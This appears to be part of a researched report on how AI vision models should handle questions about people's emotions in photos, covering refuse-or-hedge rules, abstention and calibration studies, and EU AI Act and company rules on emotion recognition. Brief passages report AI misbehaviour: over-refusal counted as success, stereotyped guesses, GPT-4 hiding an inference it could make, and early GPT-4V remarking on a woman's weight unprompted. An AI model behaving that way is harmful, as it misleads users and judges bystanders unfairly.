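A hedge such as "she may be upset" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 60%. An anxious user could read it as a tactful yes, and a more relaxed one as a no. A model can reduce this ambiguity by adding a number or stating which explanation is most likely. It should also fit the hedge to the photo. "She may be upset, or she may just be tired" would suit almost any unsmiling face, so a model that says it about all of them gives the user no information about this one.

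A description leaves the inference to the user, who may know about an argument that morning. But a selective description can still mislead. If a model mentions the friend's crossed arms but omits that the friend is leaning against the user's shoulder, it gives the wrong impression even though everything it wrote is true.

The refusal is the least informative reply, because it would be the same for a photo of a furious face and a photo of the back of someone's head. An abstention, such as "a photo can't show whether she's upset with you", also gives no judgment, but the user learns from it that the photo lacks the necessary evidence and that a second one probably won't help.

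### OpenAI's refuse-or-hedge rule

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the risks and safeguards of a model that handles text, images and sound. It includes a rule for when a model should refuse and when it should hedge, though the rule as stated there concerns voices.

OpenAI calls an inference about a speaker ungrounded if the recording alone couldn't show whether it is true. Its examples include the speaker's personality, intelligence, religion, occupation and criminal history, and it trained GPT-4o to refuse questions about them. For traits that could plausibly be clear from the recording, such as accent or nationality, the model should hedge its answer, as in "Based on the audio, they sound like they have a British accent."

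That hedge is weak because it mentions the kind of evidence but no other accent, and its wording could be the same whether the model's confidence is 60% or 99%.

GPT-4o gave the right kind of reply 84% of the time, compared with 60% for an early version. This score is hard to interpret because it combines both types of question. If the test had equal numbers of each, a model could score 84% by refusing every ungrounded question and hedging properly on 68% of the others. It could also score 84% by hedging properly every time and answering 32% of the questions about intelligence or religion. OpenAI reports the errors separately for a related task, recognizing people by their voices. The model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and complied with 83% of those it should have complied with, so its remaining errors on that task were mostly unnecessary refusals.

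The 84% shows how often the model chose the right type of reply. It isn't a measure of calibration either, because it doesn't show how often the model's hedged answers were true.

An earlier version of the rule covered photos. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) defines ungrounded inferences as those not justified by the information the user provides, such as answers to "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" OpenAI had found that early versions of the model often produced stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. It trained the model to refuse these questions and most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race, so the earlier rule didn't include hedged answers. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people when little was at stake.

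One training example pairs a photo with the question "What is this person's personality type?" The desired reply is an apology and refusal with no explanation. After training, the model refused all ungrounded requests in OpenAI's internal test. The company also scored the style of the refusals, counting only short ones as correct, and this score rose from 7.5% to 50%. A longer reply explaining why a photo can't reveal someone's personality would presumably have lowered this score, although it would have been more useful.

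Two years later, OpenAI (2025) tested three reasoning models on ungrounded questions about people in images, including some adversarial questions written to get around the models' training.

| Model | Refused ordinary requests | Refused adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |
| o1 | 95% | 82% |

A model that refused every question about every photo would score 100% on this test. The results are therefore evidence that the models seldom speculate about who is dangerous, but not that they can tell which questions a photo gives them enough information to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, lists image tests for hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content but none for ungrounded inference. The lack of a listed test is not evidence that the newer models have become worse at avoiding such inferences.

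The 2025 card also includes a text test, BBQ, that measures both kinds of error. Some of its questions about people can be answered from the passage and others can't. o3 answered 93% of the answerable questions correctly and identified 94% of the others as unanswerable. When it picked a person in answer to an unanswerable question, its choice followed a stereotype 75% of the time. o1 made such guesses slightly less often, but 95% of them followed a stereotype. Unsupported answers about people can therefore be systematically biased, which is a reason to treat them as worse than ordinary errors.

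OpenAI's rule is hard to apply to "Is she upset with me?" The GPT-4o system card doesn't list emotion as an example of either category, although outside testers had examined how the model perceives emotions. In 2023, OpenAI listed whether models should infer emotions from images as an open question. By the rule's logic, a model could hedge about whether the friend looks upset, because her face is some evidence, but shouldn't guess why.

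The 2023 definition also counts what the user writes as evidence. If the user adds, "I forgot her birthday and she hasn't spoken to me all evening," an inference that was ungrounded becomes reasonable, even though the photo is the same. A rule based on topics can't easily account for such context, and it would also refuse to name the job of a woman in a firefighter's uniform unless somebody wrote an exception. A model that judged the evidence in each case could do better if it can recognize when evidence is insufficient.

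### Do models recognize insufficient evidence?

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this with 2,079 questions about scientific images and long documents. They made about half unanswerable, for instance by masking part of a diagram or rewriting the question to ask for something that wasn't there. The table shows results for the science questions under four conditions.

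| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answerable questions right | Claude Sonnet 4.5: abstained on unanswerable ones | GPT-5: answerable questions right | GPT-5: abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| Prompt that also asks for confidence | 57.7% | 26.6% | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| Prompt with strong warnings about errors | 59.7% | 41.7% | 61.8% | 37.2% |
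| Second AI agent checks each answer | 38.2% | 82.9% | 53.6% | 61.7% |

With an ordinary prompt, the models almost never abstained, even though they were free to. Just asking for a confidence score made them abstain far more often, though a few correct answers were lost. Adding a second agent that could reject an answer had the largest effect, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it also eliminated more than a third of the correct answers. These models are no longer the newest, so the exact figures may be out of date.

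Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models tend to abstain when the image or text is missing, but try to make sense of evidence that is damaged or contradictory. This is discouraging for questions about faces, because a photo of the friend at dinner isn't missing anything obvious, and a model can always find some cue to base an answer on.

In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested whether ten vision-language models could identify when they lacked information. In one task, a model received either a film's plot summary or its poster and named the film's genres. It also stated whether the evidence was sufficient and what it would answer with both. The researchers then gave it both and checked whether its answer changed.

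For the typical combination of model and input, the answer changed for 70.1% of the films, but the model predicted a change for only 9.6%. Models labeled the evidence insufficient for 11.6% of the films. When they did, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, but these cases accounted for only 13.9% of all changes.

Javadov and colleagues conclude that claims of insufficiency are precise but too rare. For the films, however, the models' warnings were only slightly better than random ones. Because most answers changed, about 70% of random warnings would have preceded a change, and they would have covered about 11.6% of the changes. All of these figures are medians across different models, so they can't be compared exactly.

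The evidence for precision is stronger in a second task, where models answered questions about a road scene from three of a car's six cameras. The typical model changed 28.7% of its answers after seeing the other views. It changed every answer it had warned about, and these made up 58.6% of its changes. But this task had only 55 questions, and like the film task it didn't involve judging people.

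The prompt's wording mattered here too. The standard prompt included a remark that repeating an answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two of the models, the share of films for which those models predicted a change rose from about 10% to 32%, still well below the share of answers that changed.

The experiment would be easy to adapt to photographs of people. A model could judge a tightly cropped face, state whether the crop was sufficient, and then judge the full picture. The crop would not be sufficient for the photo of Serena Williams celebrating at the US Open, for example.

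An abstention can also mislead by hiding an inference the model can make. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found this in a text-only test. GPT-4 read stories in which somebody accidentally says something hurtful, such as criticising curtains that the host has just bought. When asked whether the speaker knew the curtains were new, the model often replied that the story didn't provide enough information. When asked instead which was more likely, it correctly chose that the speaker didn't know.

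A model that won't state an inference may still act on it. OpenAI found that an early version of GPT-4V, when asked to advise a woman in a photo, wrote about body weight, which the user hadn't mentioned. A model could also refuse to judge whether a friend in a dinner party photo is upset, then draft an apology when the user asks for help with a text message to her.

### When an answer is worth the risk

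Even if the evidence doesn't settle a question, a likely answer can be worth giving. Whether it is depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, G the gain from a correct answer and L the loss from an error, and count an abstention as zero. On average, answering is then worth

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive when

p > L / (L + G).

Suppose wrongly telling the user "yes, she's upset with you" could start a quarrel, so the loss from a wrong answer is 4 and the gain from a correct one is 1. The model should say "yes" only if it is more than 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, confident. If the loss equaled the gain, the threshold would be 50%, and if the loss were 19 times the gain, it would be 95%.

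The two errors can cause different losses. If wrongly saying "no" causes a loss of only 1, the model should say "yes" when the probability that the friend is upset with the user is above 80%, say "no" when it is below 50%, and abstain in between.

The rule gives an abstention a value of zero, but a reply without a verdict can be useful or frustrating. If that reply is worth V to the user, the threshold becomes (L + V) / (L + G). For someone who can't see the photo, a good description might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold from 80% to 90%. If the only alternative to a verdict is a bare refusal that leaves the user worse off by 0.5, the threshold falls to 70%. A model should therefore guess less often when it can give a good description.

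All of this assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a model has only its own estimates. If the estimates are badly calibrated, following the rule can be worse than never answering. The table shows 100 answers at each level of stated confidence, with L = 4 and G = 1.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers | What the rule recommends | Result of following it | Best possible result from answering all or none |
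|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | Answer | 90 − 40 = +50 | +50 |
| 90% | 60 | Answer | 60 − 160 = −100 | 0 |
| 70% | 90 | Abstain | 0 | +50 |

A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer will answer too often if it is overconfident and too rarely if it is underconfident. If it is still usually more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a tester can use labelled photos to find the stated confidence above which 80% of its answers are correct. That cutoff may not give 80% accuracy on other photos, for example if fewer of the people in them are angry.

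The choice of label matters as much here as it does for the calibration scores. The invented model that called 100 men angry with 80% confidence matched observers' labels 80 times and the men's own reports 30 times. At a threshold of 80%, the model would score 0 (80 − 80) if the user wanted to know what observers think, and −250 (30 − 280) if the user wanted to know what the men felt.

The science questions from the abstention study can be scored the same way, with an error four times as bad as a correct answer is good. This assumes that exactly half the questions were unanswerable and that answering one of those counts as an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about −2.5 per question with the ordinary prompt and about −0.4 with a second agent checking its answers. A system that always abstained would score 0, so a large improvement in abstention can still leave a model scoring below one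 that never answers.

### Where observation ends

A description seems to avoid this problem because anyone can check it against the photo. Some developers now train models to separate visible details from inferences. *OneEmo* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method for video. OneEmo is one of the emotion models compared earlier on facial expressions.

During training, OneEmo writes out its reasoning before it answers. A separate video model lists simple visual facts about the clip, and a language model judge compares the reasoning with this list. The judge is instructed to distinguish visible behaviour from subjective inferences, and it gives up to 5 points for consistency with the facts. Reasoning that mentions a slammed door that isn't in the clip, for example, should lose some of these points. The judge gives up to 5 more points if the answer follows from the reasoning,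 even if the answer is wrong.

The judge is more lenient about inferences. Its instructions allow any claim about an inner state that the facts don't contradict. For the friend at the dinner party, the list might contain "lips pressed together" and "looking away". Neither fact contradicts "she is upset", "she is bored" or "she is trying not to laugh", so all three could pass. The judge is supposed to deduct points when important inferences are weakly grounded, but the instructions leave the judge to decide what counts as weak.

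The reward also depends much more on the label than on the grounding. The two scores are added, divided by 10 and multiplied by 0.3, while a correct answer on a task with fixed labels earns up to 1. A drop from 5 to 3 points for consistency therefore lowers the reward by only 0.06, and a poorly grounded reply with the right label will normally score higher than a careful one with the wrong label. The small difference can still matter, because the training method compares eight replies to the same clip. If all eight have the right label, the quality of the reasoning helps determine which ones it reinforces.

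Huang and colleagues report that removing the reward for reasoning lowered the model's average score across eight tasks by 1.16 points. This suggests that the reward helps the model give the expected answers. The score doesn't directly measure whether users could rely on the model to mark its inferences as inferences.

OneEmo learned to reason from examples that have a related weakness. Another AI model wrote them after being given the correct labels, and for basic emotions its instructions followed Ekman's theory. The researchers wanted to tie each label to visible behaviour and prevent vague guesses. But if the link between faces and feelings is as loose as the laboratory evidence suggests, OneEmo also learns from them to write as though a scowl explained the label "angry".

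Nor is it always clear where observation ends, because many everyday words for what people do with their faces include an interpretation.

| What the photo shows | Everyday word | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Raised lip corners | Smiling | Pleasure or friendliness |
| Eyes directed at someone | Staring | That the look lasts a long time and may be rude |
| Lowered brows | Scowling | Displeasure |
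| Lips pressed together | Tight-lipped | That the person is holding something back |
| Teeth showing | Grinning or grimacing | Amusement in one case, pain or disgust in the other |

"Staring" is a particularly poor description of a still image, which can't show how long a look lasts. Even the plainer wording in the left column involves some judgment, since models can get gaze wrong and coders can disagree about lowered brows.

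A model could use only the terms in the left column, but "raised lip corners" would sound strange and unhelpful to most people. "Smiling" is shorter, and nearly everyone understands that people also smile when nervous or polite. Words such as "smirking" or "glaring" are riskier because they attribute a negative attitude to the person. A reasonable compromise is to use the everyday word when its extra meaning is mild and to state any stronger interpretation separately, with its uncertainty.

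### Blind users and the person in the photo

A description may be a blind user's only access to a photo. OpenAI saw the demand for such descriptions when it tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. By September 2023, the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. In response, OpenAI began designing safeguards that would let the tool describe faces without identifying anyone by name. The testers presumably wanted expressions described too, since it is useful to know that someone is smiling at you.

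Blind users have reason to object to broad refusals, but also to careless assertions. Testers complained that the model sometimes made basic errors with misleading confidence, and one reported that it had named a dish that wasn't on the menu. A sighted user who reads "she's glaring at you" can look at the photo and disagree, but a blind user may have no way to notice the mistake. The tool lets people switch from the AI to a human volunteer, who can correct an error about what the photo shows but can only offer another opinion on whether a friend in it is upset.

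The friend also has an interest in the reply. In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues that the person who has an emotion has the final authority over its meaning. Inoshita tries to derive this from the limits of measurement, whereas others had defended it on ethical grounds.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the disagreement that remains however many annotators label a face or a text. A small group of annotators tends to understate this disagreement. If people are evenly split between two emotions, for example, two annotators will agree half the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. On average, the measured entropy will be half the true value.

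Inoshita concludes that an emotion recognition system can output a confident label without having captured this division for the individual case. He adds an explicit moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative on something the system can't recover even in principle. He therefore gives that authority to the person who has the emotion, because she knows her own history, goals and situation, and because others' false claims can distort how she understands herself.

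The measurement argument supports this appealing conclusion less than it seems to. A lasting division of opinion can still be measured. With a hundred annotators, researchers can estimate the shares for a single item fairly well, as Baan and colleagues' data show, so the obstacle is mostly the cost of asking enough people. More importantly, the shares describe what observers think. The friend at the dinner party has authority because of what she knows about herself, not because she knows how a thousand strangers would label her face, and that reason would hold even if every observer agreed that she looked upset.

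Inoshita defends people's procedural authority over their own emotions, meaning that they get the last word on how to interpret what they feel. He doesn't claim they are always right. He also allows a system some limited authority where observers hardly disagree. This is risky for photos, where observers can agree and still be wrong.

The blind user's interest and the friend's can be reconciled fairly easily. A description of her pressed lips gives the blind user what sighted guests can see without stating what she feels. A hedge also respects her authority over her own feelings, as long as it presents her mood as an open question. The flat assertion is harder to defend because it makes a claim about her feelings in a conversation she isn't part of, so she can't correct it. The user may then act on it, for instance by avoiding her for the rest of the evening.

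A model could therefore describe her expression, name one or two likely explanations and suggest that the user ask her. The user may still not find out, because people who are upset with a friend often say they're fine.

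## Laws and company rules on inferring emotion

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has specific rules for systems that infer emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies, and these rules depend heavily on the setting. A manager who asks a chatbot whether an employee is upset probably breaks them, but a dinner guest who asks the same question about a friend doesn't.

### What counts as emotion recognition

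The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images, derived from someone's body or behaviour through technical processing.

The Act's recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain its provisions. *Recital 18*, as reproduced by DATUREX, lists eleven examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment and contempt. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that checks whether a pilot is getting tired isn't an emotion recognition system. Boredom isn't on the list, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the list as non-exhaustive.

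Recital 18 also excludes the mere detection of a readily apparent expression or gesture, such as a frown or a smile, unless the system uses it to identify or infer an emotion. This is close to the distinction between a display and a felt state. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. For the man with the laptop, "his brows are lowered" describes an expression, while "he is angry" infers an emotion. "He is glaring" is harder to place because it describes his expression and also suggests anger.

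The definition does not cover inferences about character. A system that rates how competent or honest a face looks, for example, infers neither an emotion nor an intention. According to OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, other parts of the Act ban predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and in most cases ban inferring race, religion or political opinions from biometric data. Neither ban mentions competence or honesty.

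### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system because it applies only when a system meets all of these conditions and neither exception applies, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out.

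To justify restricting emotion inference at work and in education, *Recital 44* of the EU AI Act cites limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which match three of the four conditions in Barrett and colleagues' review of facial expressions. It also cites the imbalance of power in these settings. Employees may find it hard to object to a system their employer has chosen, even if the system is accurate.

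The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the ban to particular cases.

| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | No, because customers aren't workers |
| A company infers a team's mood from video calls | Yes |
| An employer infers emotions during recruitment or probation | Yes |
| A school infers students' interest and attention | Yes |
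| A university tracks students' gaze in an online exam to detect cheating | No, because the system doesn't infer emotions |
| An employer looks for signs of burnout or depression | Yes, because the medical exception doesn't extend this far |
| A system infers emotions from the content of a written text | No, because the content isn't biometric data |

HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines treat keystrokes as biometric data. The ban therefore applies when an employer infers stress from how someone types, but not from what they type.

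The exceptions are narrow. Recital 44 gives therapeutic systems as an example of a medical use, and the guidelines limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify. Customers and workers can also be hard to separate, because a photo of a shop counter usually shows both. Wolters Kluwer's article concludes that a business monitoring its customers needs safeguards against detecting its workers' emotions.

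These guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Other duties and the 2026 amendments

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but regulated. Annex III to the Act lists it as a high-risk use, so the company that supplies the system must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so the law firm William Fry slightly overstates the rule when it writes that emotion recognition systems are "always" either high-risk or prohibited.

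Separately, Article 50(3) requires deployers, the people or organizations that use a system in a professional capacity, to tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, notices under Article 50 must be clear and come no later than the first interaction or exposure. Giving notice doesn't exempt an employer from the ban.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its rules, so many older summaries give the wrong date for the high-risk requirements.

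| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | February 2, 2025 | No |
| Duty to inform people | August 2, 2026 | No |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | December 2, 2027 | Yes, previously August 2, 2026 |

Even after December 2027, the high-risk requirements won't apply to most systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

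### A manager asks who is bored

Suppose a manager in France uploads a photo of a team meeting to a general-purpose chatbot and asks, "Who is bored?" The reply is that the man with the laptop looks bored.

The ban covers use as well as sale, so it applies even though nobody marketed the chatbot as an emotion recognition system. The guidelines apply the prohibitions to general-purpose systems too. The Act makes no exception for a single photo or a hedged answer. If the manager was acting for the company, the company is probably the deployer and responsible for the infringement. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission treats an organization as the deployer even when contractors or freelancers operate the system on its behalf and under its control. It is less clear who is responsible if the manager used a private account against company rules.

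Several other points are open.

The guidelines give inferring students' interest and attention as an example, which suggests that inferring boredom also counts as inferring emotion. If the manager asked "Who is tired?" instead, the exclusion for fatigue might apply, even though the model could base both answers on the same yawn.

A model that infers boredom from a man's face or posture is probably using biometric data, but one that relies on the shopping website open on his laptop may not be.

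The model could reply only that the man is resting his chin on his hand and looking at his screen. Taken alone, that is detection of a visible gesture, which the recital excludes unless a system uses it to infer an emotion. But the manager wants to know who is bored, and the Act doesn't settle whether the exclusion still applies when the model only describes the man and the manager infers the emotion.

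A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot hasn't clearly sold a system "to infer emotions". Under the guidelines, providers should take measures against foreseeable misuse, but the guidelines don't specify how often a model must refuse requests to infer emotions.

The answer about the provider also affects the high-risk rules, which depend on a system's intended purpose. A shop that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for reading customers' moods can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider normally has to help the shop comply, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider's usage policy can therefore affect its legal duties.

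Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission's AI Office supervises a provider that built both the chatbot and the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most businesses that use the chatbot. A complaint about the meeting photo could therefore involve two authorities, one for the provider and one for the manager's employer.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies' usage policies also apply outside the EU. They are rules for customers, separate from the training that makes a model refuse or hedge.

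OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, closely follow the Act. They forbid inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational settings, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI revised its policies in January 2025, four days before the EU ban took effect, to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. On character, the policies go further than the Act's emotion rules and forbid evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data.

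Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids building or supporting "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and doesn't limit the ban to particular settings. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, gives November 12, 2026 as the current version's effective date. It isn't clear that the rule covers one question about one photo. *Updating our Usage Policy*, published when Anthropic introduced the clause, gave interrogation as an example, and the clause still appears in a section on surveillance and criminal justice. That section allows analysis that people have agreed to, including in consumer apps where a user has opted in, but the friend in the dinner party photo hasn't opted in.

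Anthropic also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. A business that uses the model to screen applicants or evaluate workers must have a qualified person review the model's recommendation and must tell those affected that AI was involved.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention emotions, but it forbids illegal activities, monitoring people without their consent, and using biometrics without legally required consent. It also forbids automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervises them.

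The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three questions about photos.

| Question | AI Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asks which employees look bored | Probably illegal | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden where illegal |
| A dinner guest asks whether a friend is upset | Not banned | No specific ban | Unclear | No specific ban |
| A recruiter asks which applicant looks more trustworthy | Outside the emotion ban | Probably forbidden | Forbidden without notice or consent; human review required | Human supervision required for automated decisions |

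In June 2022, before the Act existed, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of its Azure Face service that inferred emotional states, along with others that predicted attributes such as age and gender. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people. Face was an older kind of classifier, but Microsoft later wrote a similar rule for language models. A 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred customers from trying to infer emotional states from facial expressions, facial movements or speech patterns.

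### What people find acceptable

Public attitudes also depend on what a system infers and where it is used. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (2022), Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues asked 3,745 people without AI expertise what a system should infer from portrait photos. Some considered a system that selects advertisements, and others considered one that helps with hiring.

Participants rejected inferences about trustworthiness and likability for both advertising and hiring. They accepted inferences about skin colour and gender for advertising but not for hiring. Accuracy alone can't explain that difference, since a system would be equally accurate about gender in both cases.

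The researchers also analysed 29,760 written justifications and found two main kinds. Some were about evidence, for example that a face can't show whether someone is trustworthy. Others were about consequences, such as whether the inference would help or harm the person. Recital 44 includes both concerns. But the survey covered only two commercial uses, so it doesn't show whether people would mind a friend asking a chatbot about their expression.

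### No required level of calibration

Neither the AI Act's emotion rules nor these company policies require a particular level of calibration. If a model labelled employees "bored, 90%" and was right nine times out of ten, the workplace ban would still apply. A badly calibrated model could output "she's upset, 95%" for the dinner guest without breaking the ban.

Lawmakers have a good reason not to make the workplace ban depend on calibration. Better calibration would reduce false accusations of boredom, but it wouldn't reduce the employer's power over employees or make the monitoring less intrusive. The ban's drawback is that it does nothing about overconfident answers where emotion inference remains legal.

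The high-risk requirements come closest to a quality standard. From December 2027, Article 15 will require high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and providers will have to declare that level and how they measured it. The article sets no minimum and doesn't mention calibration. A provider could therefore declare how often its system matches observers' labels without reporting how well the system's stated confidence matches its accuracy.
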